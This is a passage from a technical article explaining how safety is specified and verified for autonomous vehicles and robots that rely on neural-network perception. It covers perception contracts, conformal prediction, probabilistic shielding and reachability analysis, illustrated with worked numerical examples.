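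Hsieh solves this by treating the camera and the network as one component. It takes the true state and environmental conditions, such as weather and light, and outputs an estimate of a measurable quantity, such as the distance from the lane centre. The obvious specification is that the estimate should be close to the true value. The bound then has the same form as for the car's sensor, except that it can vary with the state and the environment. In most of this work, the network does only the sensing, and a conventional program turns its estimates into actions.

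### Perception contracts

A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates. As Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it, a contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system satisfies its safety property even if, at every step, the controller receives an arbitrary member of M(x) in place of the network's estimate.

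If both conditions hold, the real system is safe. The car's sensor bound is a simple contract in which M(p) is the interval from p − 0.25 to p + 0.25. The proof by induction established its correctness, but its conformance was assumed.

The definition requires the contract to cover every state the system can reach, but the designer doesn't know those states until the proof is finished. Li and colleagues say the designer can avoid this apparent circularity by starting with a very crude overestimate of those states, then using the contract to prove something much stronger.

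A contract with very large sets would be easy to conform to, but the controller could not cope with every estimate in them. With very small sets, correctness would be easy to prove and the network would keep breaking the contract. Hsieh's method, which *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes in an earlier form, lets the safety property decide the size:

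1. Choose the safety property, and find an invariant that the controller preserves when its estimates are exact.
2. Divide the states into cells. In each cell, run the network on images whose true state is known and fit a linear function that predicts its average estimate. This function gives the centre of the set M(x), so a consistent bias in the network shifts the set.
3. Find the estimates that would make the controller break the invariant at the next step. An optimisation program computes the shortest distance from the centre to any such estimate, over all states in the cell, and the radius of the set is slightly less than this distance.
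4. Put the contract in place of the network in the controller's code, and check the combination with a program verifier.
5. Test on new images how often the network's estimates fall inside the set.

The third step is to calculate how much sensor error the controller can tolerate. This calculation doesn't depend on the network's accuracy and requires no images. For the car in the crosswind, the formula is K = R − Δ − 3ε. If the controller deviates by up to 0.4 from y − 2x, it could tolerate an error of up to 0.53 from a camera that replaced the position sensor.

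### Keeping to a lane by camera

Hsieh applied the method to a simulated electric vehicle that must stay within 2 m of the lane centre. A network called LaneNet marks the lane-line pixels, and further software uses them to estimate the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The controller steers by the angle plus an amount that increases with the distance. The invariant requires that the combined error in distance and angle never grows. The test images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn.

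With the finest division, into 160 cells, the network's estimates fell inside the contract more than 90% of the time in several cells. Smaller cells gave better results because a linear function fits the network more closely over a smaller region, and a difficult state shrinks the permitted set for fewer others. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised the percentage of estimates inside the contract.

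The lowest scores came from the safest states, where the vehicle was near the lane centre and pointing straight ahead. The invariant doesn't allow the error to grow, so when the error is already zero, even a slightly wrong estimate breaks it. These low scores were therefore the fault of the invariant rather than the network. Hsieh also tried a looser invariant, which lets the combined error grow as long as it stays below 1.27. The low scores at the centre disappeared, and those that remained were near the limits of the permitted region, where a wrong estimate can do real harm.

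He repeated the study with a farm robot that drives between two rows of corn. The safety property requires the robot to stay within 38 cm of the middle and limits its angle to 30 degrees. At a larger angle, the robot might still be clear of the corn, but the network's estimates become so poor that the robot may never recover. A state predicate can therefore include a condition whose only purpose is to keep the perception network reliable.

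### Finding out which weather is safe

If the contract fails, the designer can sometimes still complete the proof by excluding certain environments. Li and colleagues automated this with two programs. The first learns a contract from data, using one regression for the centres of the sets and another for their radii, which are made large enough for the sets to contain a chosen share of the estimates. The second computes a set that contains every state the system could reach under the contract. If part of this set violates the safety property, the first program splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes the environments in which the estimates are worst, and learns a new contract. If the whole set violates the property at some moment, the program reports a counterexample.

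They tested it on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The state has six components: three for position, two for direction and one for speed. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position and direction. The aircraft approaches from over 2 km away along a 3-degree slope, and it has to stay inside a sequence of boxes that get smaller towards the runway. The environmental variables are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

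After twelve rounds, the program had found a set of light conditions for which the contract was correct. The excluded conditions included very dim and very bright light, as expected. They also included near-normal ambient light with the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees, because the sun's glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the points. In dimmer ambient light, sun at the same angle helped, and the landing was safe. A specification with separate permitted ranges for brightness and sun angle would therefore have to exclude safe conditions or include dangerous ones.

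The second system was a racing drone that had to fly through a series of gates in fog and poor light. Its state had twelve components, and its software estimated its position and heading by comparing camera images with a model of the room. The program needed 23 rounds and ended with a region of conditions around clear air and good light.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Required share of estimates inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
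| Share measured on the data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe simulated flights in the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe simulated flights in the excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The result also depends on the range of starting states. The landing analysis succeeded for starting heights of 118 to 122 m. With heights of 100 to 140 m and a wider range of starting distances, the program returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated flights from the states it identified violated the safety property.

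### Tested, but not proved

The main objection to perception contracts is that nobody proves the perception software conforms to them. The theorem about the aircraft requires every estimate to be inside the contract, but in tests 7.6% were outside, as were 27.6% for the drone. The theorem's assumption is therefore false in both cases, and the claim that the real perception software is safe depends on the simulated flights. Thirty safe flights can't rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

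Even a perfect test score would not prove that the network always stays inside the contract. Hsieh used at least 300 images per cell, which by a standard statistical inequality gives 90% confidence that the true share of estimates inside the contract is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share. If all 300 estimates conform, the network might still break the contract 6% of the time. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that would be more than once every two seconds on average.

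Hsieh replies that nothing can be proved mathematically about the camera, because the image depends on lighting, road surface and other factors, some of them unknown. But a contract makes better testing possible. Testing whole vehicles means waiting for rare crashes, and he cites an estimate that it would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving to show that automated vehicles match the fatality rate of human drivers. Every image with a known true state tests the contract, and the results show in which states and conditions the network is weakest.

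The landing tests also suggest that violating the contract is seldom dangerous. The 30 safe flights produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 410 violated the contract, or about 14 per flight. Only one flight left the set of states that the analysis had computed, and it still landed safely. Meeting the contract is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and a single bad estimate among many good ones usually does little harm to a slowly moving aircraft. The theorem doesn't cover this, as it doesn't distinguish one bad estimate from a hundred in a row.

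I would be wrong to read the measured share as a probability that the system is safe, and Hsieh warns against this himself.

The share depends on which states and conditions the tester sampled, and the vehicle may meet a different mixture on the road. Li and colleagues likewise restrict their results to the case where the sampled conditions match those in use. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore builds the abstraction from sample runs, derives the guarantee, and then treats validation in a deployment setting as a separate task.

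### From the estimate back to the state

A perception contract starts from the true state, which a moving vehicle doesn't have, and gives the set of estimates the sensor could return. An inverse contract starts from the estimate and gives the set of true states that could have produced it. The two look alike for the car's sensor, where a reading of 1 means the position is between 0.75 and 1.25, but they can differ greatly. If a camera returned 2 for every position from 2 to 3, the perception contract would give a single estimate for each position, while the inverse contract would give the whole interval from 2 to 3 for the estimate 2. At that estimate, a cautious controller would have to allow for the car being at the edge of the road.

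Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used an inverse contract to land a real quadcopter. The quadcopter received its own position from a motion-capture system in the room, but it had to find the landing pad by camera. The two sources were not synchronised, and this caused most of the error. From 5,000 measurements, a small network learned to draw an ellipsoid around each estimate that should contain the pad's true position. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the pad and also large ones, because an ellipsoid that filled the room would always be right and never be useful. (Conformal prediction is another way to obtain such sets from data.)

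If the ellipsoid fitted into a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high, the quadcopter flew to the pad and switched off its motors. Otherwise it flew to the near side of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all ten runs. When every estimate was instead given a tiny ellipsoid, so that the quadcopter always acted on its first measurement, it failed in nine. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the motors never stop outside the target box. The quadcopter might never land, because a new measurement need not be more accurate than the last.

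Sun and colleagues also increased the camera's image buffer, which made the images lag further behind the motion-capture data:

| Buffer size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ellipsoids that missed the pad | 0.19% | 0.93% | 2.05% | 4.07% | 11.05% |

The network had learned from data with a buffer size of 1. Changing one software setting, with the same camera and room, made misses almost sixty times as frequent. A contract learned from data therefore needs to record the sensor's timing as well as the weather and light.

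### Correcting estimates while driving

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the inverse set to protect an existing controller. At each step, the software generates a set of states that could have produced the network's estimate and picks the riskiest of those inside the invariant. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in that state. For example, if the car in front might be anywhere from 15 to 25 m away, the controller brakes as if it were 15 m away.

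They tested this in a driving simulator with three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers, 54 combinations in all. The vehicle had to stay in its lane and avoid the car in front. With perfect estimates, all 54 runs were safe. With estimates from the perception networks, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 runs safe, or 73%, and those runs took on average 2.8% longer. They chose the five kinds of bad weather to be extreme, so we can infer little about ordinary driving from the 73% figure.

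On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues found from their logs that in each of the 12 remaining failures, the true state had been outside the set at some point. The controller also seems to matter. One of the three controllers accounted for nine of these failures and another for three, while the third was safe on every road in all weather conditions. The same correction may be adequate for one controller but not another, either because some controllers tolerate more error or because some take the vehicle into states where the estimates are worse.

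The method's proof also assumes that an action that is safe in one state is safe in any less risky state. This suits braking, because braking hard enough for a gap of 15 m is also enough for a gap of 25 m. It suits steering less well, because a car near the left edge of its lane and a car near the right edge are equally at risk but need opposite corrections. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error and did not prove that the measure satisfies this assumption.

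### Modelling the camera itself

All these methods treat the perception network as a black box and sample its behaviour. The alternative is to model only the camera and verify the real network together with that model.

Katz and colleagues did this for a small aircraft that taxies at 5 m/s using a camera on its wing. They trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre of the runway, its heading error, and two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the perception network gives a single network with four inputs, which is small enough for existing verifiers. They divided the possible states into cells, computed the range of steering commands for each cell, and used these ranges to find which cells the aircraft could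 reach next. In this way they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches its centre.

The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but not real images outside that range. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training picture to the closest image the generator can produce. This test is less direct than checking conformance to a contract, which compares the network's estimates themselves, because two images with similar pixels can still lead the network to different estimates. The pictures also all came from one 200-metre stretch of a single runway.

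Verification was possible only after major simplification. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), colour images of 200 by 360 pixels were reduced to grey images of 8 by 16, cutting each image from 216,000 numbers to 128, and a smaller network replaced the first generator.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, address another weakness of such generators, which is that their extra inputs have no physical meaning. A proof that covers all values of these inputs from −1 to 1 therefore doesn't identify which weather conditions it covers. In the newer model, each extra input is a physical quantity, such as the lighting, with a stated range, so an engineer can see which conditions the guarantee covers. The model also reproduced unseen images more faithfully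 than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

The verification procedure settles a cell of states by either proving it safe or finding a run from it that fails. For an emergency-braking system with grey images, it settled the whole state space, including the 38% that the best earlier verifier had left unresolved. For the colour version, which nobody had verified before, it settled over 80% using the new camera model. Because both outcomes count as settled, these figures don't measure the share of states that are safe.

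The lighting stayed constant within each training run, but the verification allows it to change to any value in its range from one image to the next. This assumption is pessimistic in the same way as letting the car's sensor error jump from 0.25 to −0.25 in one step. Limiting how fast the lighting can change might make more of the remaining cells provable.

Estornell and colleagues avoid a learned camera model by building the mapping from states to images out of geometric transformations, with bounds on the images that can result. For a simple scene, such a model means that much less has to be checked by testing. But Katz and colleagues object that an exact geometric mapping often doesn't exist for complicated real-world scenes, and nearly all the scenes a camera sees on a public road are complicated.

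## What if the bounds hold only with some probability?

Many sensors are specified by a standard deviation, with no maximum error. Suppose the errors of the car's position sensor are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. A reading is then off by more than the bound of 0.25 about 1.24% of the time. The chance that 100 readings in a row all stay within the bound is 0.9876 to the power 100, or about 29%, so the car's theorem does not apply to the other 71% of such runs.

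A wider bound covers more runs but leaves the network less tolerance:

| Sensor bound ε | Readings outside it | Chance that 100 in a row are valid | Network tolerance K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 81 | 29% | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 370 | 76% | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 16,000 | 99.4% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 99.99% | 0.50 |

Even with a bound of 0.5, a car that takes ten readings a second gets one with an error outside the bound about every two days of driving. No finite bound covers every possible error, because a normal distribution has no largest value.

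An invalid reading removes the guarantee but rarely takes the car off the road. Under the exact law y − 2x, the car's next heading point q is −2e′ + e, where e′ and e are the new and previous sensor errors. The car can leave the road only if |q| > 2. With these errors, q has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so |q| exceeds 2 less than once in 10¹⁸ steps.

The same fact suggests a better specification, which bounds −2e′ + e instead of each error separately. The proof reserves 0.75 of the 3 units of road for sensor error and requires only that this combination stay within 0.75. The combination exceeds 0.75 at about 0.08% of steps. Over 100 steps, the chance that this ever happens is at most 8%, so the car stays on the road throughout with a probability of at least 92%, and the network keeps its tolerance of 1.25. (The solver would have to check the network on a slightly wider range, since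 some readings would now exceed 3.25.) The 92% holds for every permitted sequence of wind shifts, because only the sensor error is treated as random.

### Bounded safety

A statement of this kind is called bounded safety. A state has this property, for a horizon n and a failure probability δ, if the runs that start from it satisfy

*Pr(the state predicate holds at every step from 0 to n) ≥ 1 − δ.*

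*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applies this definition to agents that learn their world model from experience. Before each action, a program simulates several possible futures. If a high enough share of them stay safe, the learned controller acts. Otherwise, a backup controller trained only to avoid violations takes over.

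The share of simulated runs that are safe is an estimate, so it has to exceed 1 − δ by a margin. To establish δ = 5% with a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence, a standard inequality requires about 3,700 simulated runs, of which at least 97% must be safe. That confidence applies to the learned world model, so it doesn't cover hazards the model leaves out, such as ice. How well the backup controller works also depends on its training, which Goodall and Belardinelli's argument assumes has converged.

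The horizon matters more here than for worst-case properties. If the chance of failure at each step never falls below some fixed positive number, failure is certain in the long run. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts its guarantees to a finite number of steps.

### Sets that probably contain the true state

The figures for the car depend on the errors being normal, which is hard to justify for a neural network that reads images. Conformal prediction does without this assumption. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the recipe and uses it to decide when a robot's fallback controller should take over from one that might spill a bottle:

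1. Collect n examples that were not part of the training data and whose true state is known.
2. Give each example a score for how badly the network's output fits the true state. For the car, this could be the size of the position error.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, form the set of all states whose score does not exceed the threshold.

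The set of all states within a threshold distance of the estimate contains the true state with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 examples and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.22, the set consists of all positions within 0.22 of the estimate. The method requires the examples and the new image to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely.

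Dropping the assumption of a normal distribution requires more data. The rank can't exceed n, so 99 examples support at most 99% confidence. For a failure rate of one in 1.7 million, the method needs about 1.7 million labelled examples, whereas a few hundred readings are enough to estimate a standard deviation.

The probability is also an average over states. Suppose a car spends 95% of its time near the centre line, where its sets always contain the true position, and 5% near the edge, where they never do. The sets meet a 95% guarantee even though they are always wrong near the edge, where the car is in danger.

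### A shield that acts on the whole set

Scarbro and colleagues use these sets in a shield. They first compute which actions the shield would permit if the agent knew its state exactly. An action is permitted in a state if, given the best possible choices afterwards, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most λ. The real agent has only a set of possible states, so the shield permits an action only if it is permitted in every state in that set.

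They prove that an agent that follows the exact-state shield reaches an unsafe state within m steps with a probability of at most

*1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ.*

The theorem assumes that the agent starts in a state with a permitted action and never reaches a state in which the shield permits nothing. It also assumes perfect perception. Scarbro and colleagues leave to future work a proof for the shield that uses conformal sets.

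The bound weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. The paper's experiment uses values of λ from 0.1 to 0.3 and runs of up to 30 steps. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound on the failure probability is 96%. Looking further ahead when building the shield doesn't improve the bound. The paper gives a small example that fails exactly as often as the bound allows.

To guarantee a risk of at most 5% over 30 steps, λ would have to be about 0.0017. In their model of an aircraft on a taxiway, a shield this strict would block every command from the first step. Each steering command has a 10% chance of turning into one of the other two. Even when the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight ahead, a command to go straight has a 10% chance of making it turn, followed by at least a 5% chance of turning too far at the next step. The combined risk is at least 0.5%, which is already above the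 0.17% limit, and the other two commands are riskier.

The experiment used a small simulated robot with a camera in place of the aircraft. The network sorted each image into one of five positions and one of three headings. Scarbro and colleagues measured how often the network returned each set of states and put these frequencies into a probabilistic model, which a program analysed for runs of up to 30 steps. They compared confidence levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5% with a baseline that used only the network's single best estimate.

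Higher confidence made failures rarer but the sets larger, and often no action is permitted in every state of a large set. The agent seldom got stuck at 95% and completed more runs than the baseline, but at higher levels it got stuck so often that it completed fewer. A low failure rate is therefore weak evidence for a shield unless the rate of getting stuck is also reported. An aircraft on the ground can stop and call for help, but the crosswind car cannot, because the wind keeps pushing it.

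### Planning with a margin

Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* that demanding absolute safety can make no sense when the noise is normally distributed. They certify each action of a learned controller in a way that allows for such noise.

At every step, a program looks for a backup plan that begins with the learned controller's proposed action and ends in a state known to be safe. If there is no such plan, the program changes the action as little as necessary to obtain one. The plan describes an idealised vehicle without noise. A second controller keeps the real vehicle close to the planned path, and a region around that path, called a tube, contains the real vehicle with a chosen probability at each step. The plan has to stay far enough from the road's edge for the whole tube to fit on the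 road.

Their example is a simulated car that must keep within 1 m of the centre of a narrow road while it learns to follow a winding path. For a tube with 98% probability, the plan must stay within 0.87 m of the centre. Without certification, the car often left the road during the first 30 attempts. With certification it never did, although it learned a little more slowly and ended up slightly worse at following the path.

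The 98% applies to each step separately, which is a much weaker guarantee than 98% for a whole run. If a different 2% of runs left the road at each step, the stated constraint would still hold, but every run would have left the road within 50 steps, which is five seconds at this car's ten steps per second. The simulation results were far better than this, but the theorem doesn't account for the difference.

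The 98% combines two kinds of probability. The first is the chance that a set computed from data bounds the world model's error. This set is either right or wrong for the whole run, so its chance of being wrong counts once. The second is the chance that the noise stays within its bounds. The noise is new at every step, so its chances of exceeding them can add up.

### Worst case within a probable error bound

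*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) introduces probability at only one point. Its shield, SPICE, protects an agent while the agent is still learning its controller and world model. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on the present that guarantees a given condition later. For example, the weakest precondition for x + 1 to be positive is that x is greater than −1.

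In their example, a car has to keep its speed at or below 1. Each step adds a tenth of the acceleration to the speed, plus an unknown error of at most 0.01. The speed is now 0.9, and the shield looks two steps ahead. With the worst errors, accelerations a₁ and a₂ must satisfy

*0.9 + 0.1a₁ + 0.01 ≤ 1 and 0.9 + 0.1a₁ + 0.1a₂ + 0.02 ≤ 1.*

So a₁ can be at most 0.9, and a₁ + a₂ can be at most 0.8. If the car can't brake, a₂ is at least zero, so a₁ can be at most 0.8. When the learned controller outputs an acceleration of 1, the shield therefore applies 0.8.

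The calculation covers every error up to the bound, just as the crosswind proof does. But the bound comes from a learned model, which may be off by more than the bound with a probability of up to δ at any step. Anderson and colleagues prove that the system is safe at step i with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ⁱ, for steps within the shield's lookahead. For 95% at the fifth step, δ must be about 1% or less. (The formula they print for converting a safety target into a model error would accept 98% in this case, so it must contain a mistake.)

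Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with two other learning methods on ten simulated tasks. On average, SPICE had 89% fewer safety violations during training than one method and 73% fewer than the other, which uses a neural network to predict danger. But the results varied widely between tasks. SPICE had 2 violations in one obstacle task and 1,861 in another, where the neural method had 1,773. They suggest two causes for the violations, errors in the simplified model and dangers beyond the shield's short lookahead. The agent also has no model to protect it in the first round of training. The theorem may be correct, but it is a poor guide to the agent's behavior in tasks with thousands of violations.

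### Errors that come together

The 29% figure for the crosswind car assumed independent errors. Suppose the sensor has a fixed offset, drawn from the same normal distribution when the car starts. Each reading still has a 1.24% chance of being invalid, but now 98.8% of runs have no invalid readings, and in the rest every reading is invalid. If we know only the chance that each reading is invalid, we can bound the chance of any invalid reading in a run by adding 1.24% over 100 steps. This gives 124%, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

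Correlation between errors also changes how much harm they do. The standard deviation of −2e′ + e is 0.22 for independent errors, 0.1 for a constant offset, and 0.3 for errors of constant size that change sign at every step. The chance of exceeding the sensor's share of 0.75 at a given step is 0.08% for independent errors, practically zero for a constant offset, and 1.24% for errors that alternate in sign. A specification that gives only the distribution of individual errors doesn't distinguish these cases.

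One remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. If each run's score is its largest sensor error, the conformal threshold bounds all errors in a new run, however they depend on each other. For 95% confidence, 19 recorded runs are enough in principle. Bounding each of 100 steps separately would require 99.95% confidence per step, and therefore about 2,000 runs. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that loose bounds do more harm over a long horizon because the computed set of reachable states grows at each step. It also notes that perception error often varies with the state, so one threshold for the whole run may be too large in states where the error is small.

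### When calibration no longer applies

A shield can invalidate its own calibration. Scarbro and colleagues point out that the calibration data initially come from an unshielded agent acting at random. Once the shield is on, the agent visits different states, so the old and new images are no longer exchangeable. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place and repeating the process, but they have not shown that this leads to a valid guarantee.

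*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids the problem by estimating, for each true state, how often the network returns each possible output. These rates don't depend on how often the agent visits the state. Each rate gets a confidence interval, and the intervals are wide enough that they all contain the true rates with a chosen probability. The shield then tracks how likely each state is, given everything observed so far, and permits an action only if it is probably safe for all rates within the intervals.

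In their worked example, an action is safe only in the first of two states, and the agent's probability of being in that state is between 40% and 60%. It then receives an output that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in the first state and 20% to 40% of the time in the second. The lowest updated probability is

*0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%,*

and the highest is 87%. The shield permits the action if the required probability is 50% and blocks it if it is 60%.

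This calculation treats each output as new evidence. If the agent stays where it is and gets the same output ten times, the lowest probability rises to 99.4%. But if a single patch of glare caused all ten outputs, they provide no more evidence than one output would, and the lowest probability should still be 54%. The intervals don't account for this because they describe only how often a mistake occurs, not whether it persists.

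The intervals also offer little protection against new conditions. Scarbro and Mangal present them as a safeguard against changes in the network's error rates after deployment, but their width depends on the amount of data, so more images from clear days would narrow them even if fog remained just as likely. An example with 15 states, 15 possible outputs and 55 images per state is roughly the size of the calibration set in the taxiway experiment. For 95% confidence in all 225 intervals together, a mistake that never occurred in a state's 55 images could still happen up to 15% of the time. With a thousand times as many images, that limit falls to 0.017%.

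When conditions change, the smallest probabilities change by the largest factor. If fog doubles the standard deviation of the car's sensor error to 0.2, errors above 0.25 become 17 times as frequent, rising from 1.24% to 21%. Errors above 0.5 become more than 20,000 times as frequent, going from one in 1.7 million to one in 81. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, recommends robust versions of conformal prediction for such shifts. These enlarge the prediction sets to allow for a limited change in the distribution, so the designer still has to supply a hard bound on how much conditions can change. According to the survey, designing controllers with guarantees that run from perception to action is still an open problem.

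### When a worst-case bound is the better choice

A worst-case bound is better when physics or engineering supplies a credible limit and the design can accommodate it. If the car's sensor has a self-test that rejects any reading off by more than 0.25, and the car never has to do without a reading, adding a probability would only weaken the theorem. A worst-case bound is also better when somebody might choose the disturbances on purpose, because the errors caused by a person interfering with the sensor don't follow the same distribution as the calibration data.

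Hard bounds are also preferable when an agent will run for a long time. At ten steps a second, 10,000 hours of driving is 360 million steps. To keep the total chance of an invalid reading below 1% without assuming independence, the chance per step has to be below about one in 36 billion. Calibrating each reading separately to that level would take some 36 billion labelled examples, collected under unchanged conditions.

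## How are such properties proved for more realistic systems?

The proof for the crosswind car is short because a single quantity, q, sums up the car's motion. Most systems have no such quantity. A racing car that steers round corners by laser, for example, follows equations that nobody can simplify in a few lines of algebra. Some methods for these systems compute where the system can go, others check a condition produced by a training program, and others rely on a person to write the proof.

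### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis starts from the set of permitted starting states and computes a set containing every state the system could be in one step later, under any disturbances within their bounds. It repeats this from each new set for a given number of steps. If every state in every set satisfies the state predicate, the property holds for that many steps. The specification therefore consists of a starting set, a world model, a controller, bounds, a predicate and a number of steps.

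A program needs a simple shape, such as a box, to store each set, and this shape is usually larger than the true set. The crosswind car shows how much this can matter. Take the control law y − 2x with an exact sensor, and let m be the car's velocity plus the wind speed, v + w. The model then reduces to

*p′ = p + m + d and m′ = −p′.*

From rest, p and m cancel after every step, so the car never gets further than 1 unit from the centre line.

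Suppose a tool stores the reachable states as a box, with one range for p and another for m. After the first step, both ranges run from −1 to 1. The box doesn't record that p and m always cancel, so the tool has to allow for p = 1 together with m = 1. A further shift of 1 would take the car to 3.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest the car can really be from the centre line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
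| Furthest according to the box | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

At the third step the box extends beyond the road, so the proof fails even though no run leaves the road. Specialists call this growth the wrapping effect. Each step encloses the true set in a larger shape, and the next step starts from that shape, including the states the system can't reach. A shape with slanted sides could represent the relation p + m = 0 and wouldn't grow here. But when the motion is curved or a neural network steers, simple shapes rarely fit exactly, and some growth remains.

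Starting from a smaller set also helps, because the shapes then fit more closely. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) relied on this in *Case Study* to verify a small autonomous racing car that drives through corridors with right-angled turns. The car's state consists of its two position coordinates, speed and heading. A neural network steers using distances from a laser scanner, while the throttle stays constant. The property is that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during a run of seven seconds, or 70 control steps, which is long enough to take one corner and get about halfway down the next corridor.

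The laser makes the sets grow quickly. If a wall is 0.75 m to the side and a ray meets it at an angle of 10 degrees, the scanner measures 4.32 m. At 9 degrees it measures 4.79 m, so one degree of uncertainty in the car's heading adds almost half a metre of uncertainty to the reading. Near a corner, a ray might hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both possibilities.

The scanner has 1,081 rays, but Ivanov and colleagues' tool, Verisig, could handle only about 40. They divided the 20 cm range of starting positions into pieces of 0.5 cm or less and verified each piece separately. For one controller with 21 rays and two layers of 64 neurons, each piece took 79 minutes on average, or about 53 hours for all 40. With 41 rays, the total was over 300 hours, and two of the 100 pieces were still unfinished after a day each. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the time. Most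 of the rest was spent on the car's motion and the laser, so a faster network verifier alone would have made little difference.

Verisig succeeded for ten of the twelve controllers with 21 rays. The model has no sensor error, since every ray returns the exact distance to a wall. In a real corridor, reflective surfaces made some rays miss the wall, and the car crashed in 48 of 120 runs. When most of these surfaces were covered, it crashed in 11 of 120.

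Tools have improved since then, and an annual competition called ARCH-COMP tracks their progress on physical systems controlled by software. However, Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the competing tools typically prove safety only for a finite number of steps, rarely more than a few hundred. For a car that adjusts its steering ten times a second, 300 steps is half a minute of driving.

### Disturbance and sensor error as an opponent

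Hamilton-Jacobi analysis works backwards from failure, treating the system's operation as a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbances to make it fail. Let l(x) be the margin of safety in state x, which is positive when the state satisfies the predicate. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin the opponent can force between time t and the end of the horizon. If V(x, t) is positive, the system is safe from that state, whatever the opponent does.

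A program computes V on a grid of states. At the end of the horizon, the value is simply the margin. The program then moves back through time in small steps, roughly according to the rule

*V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and min V(x′, t + Δt),*

where x′ is the state a moment later and the minimum runs over everything the opponent can do. The exact version in continuous time is a differential equation, which gives the method its name.

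The usual analysis also looks for the best control action in each state, which assumes that the controller knows the true state. A controller with an inaccurate sensor doesn't. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the controller in advance. The controller then becomes part of the system, and the opponent chooses both the disturbance and the error in the state estimate. The specification limits the error in each component of the state.

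If the controller is a neural network, finding the worst error at every grid point is difficult. Lin and colleagues use a network verifier to compute the range of actions the network could return for any permitted error, then let the opponent choose any action in this range. This step can make the opponent too powerful and so cause the analysis to reject a safe state, but it can't cause the analysis to accept an unsafe one.

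They tested the method on an aircraft that taxies at 5 m/s and uses a camera to find the centre of the runway, the same kind of system that Katz and colleagues studied. The three state variables are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its distance along the runway and its heading. A network estimates position and heading from each image, and a simple formula converts these into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m from the centre line within 20 seconds. With 101 grid points in each dimension, the program computed about a million values in under two seconds.

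Lin and colleagues chose error bounds that contained a given share of the errors in a set of test images. With the original controller, an aircraft starting on the centre line was safe under bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors, but not at 99.7%. The analysis also finds the errors that cause a failure, which helps to explain a design's flaws. One controller reacted so strongly to its estimated position that a wrong estimate made it steer the aircraft off the runway. Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis for many controller settings and found some that remained safe at 99.7%.

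As with the crosswind car's sensor, a rare error becomes much more likely over a whole run. At ten images a second, if errors are independent, 47% of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds.

Their other system was a lunar rover whose position estimate gets worse in the dark. With its headlights off, the error bound grows by 0.1 m in each position coordinate and 0.02 radians in heading every second. Switching the lights on resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. The analysis computes how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and the rover turns on its lights only when it has to. For comparison, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each grid point. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states because random errors seldom combine in the most harmful way.

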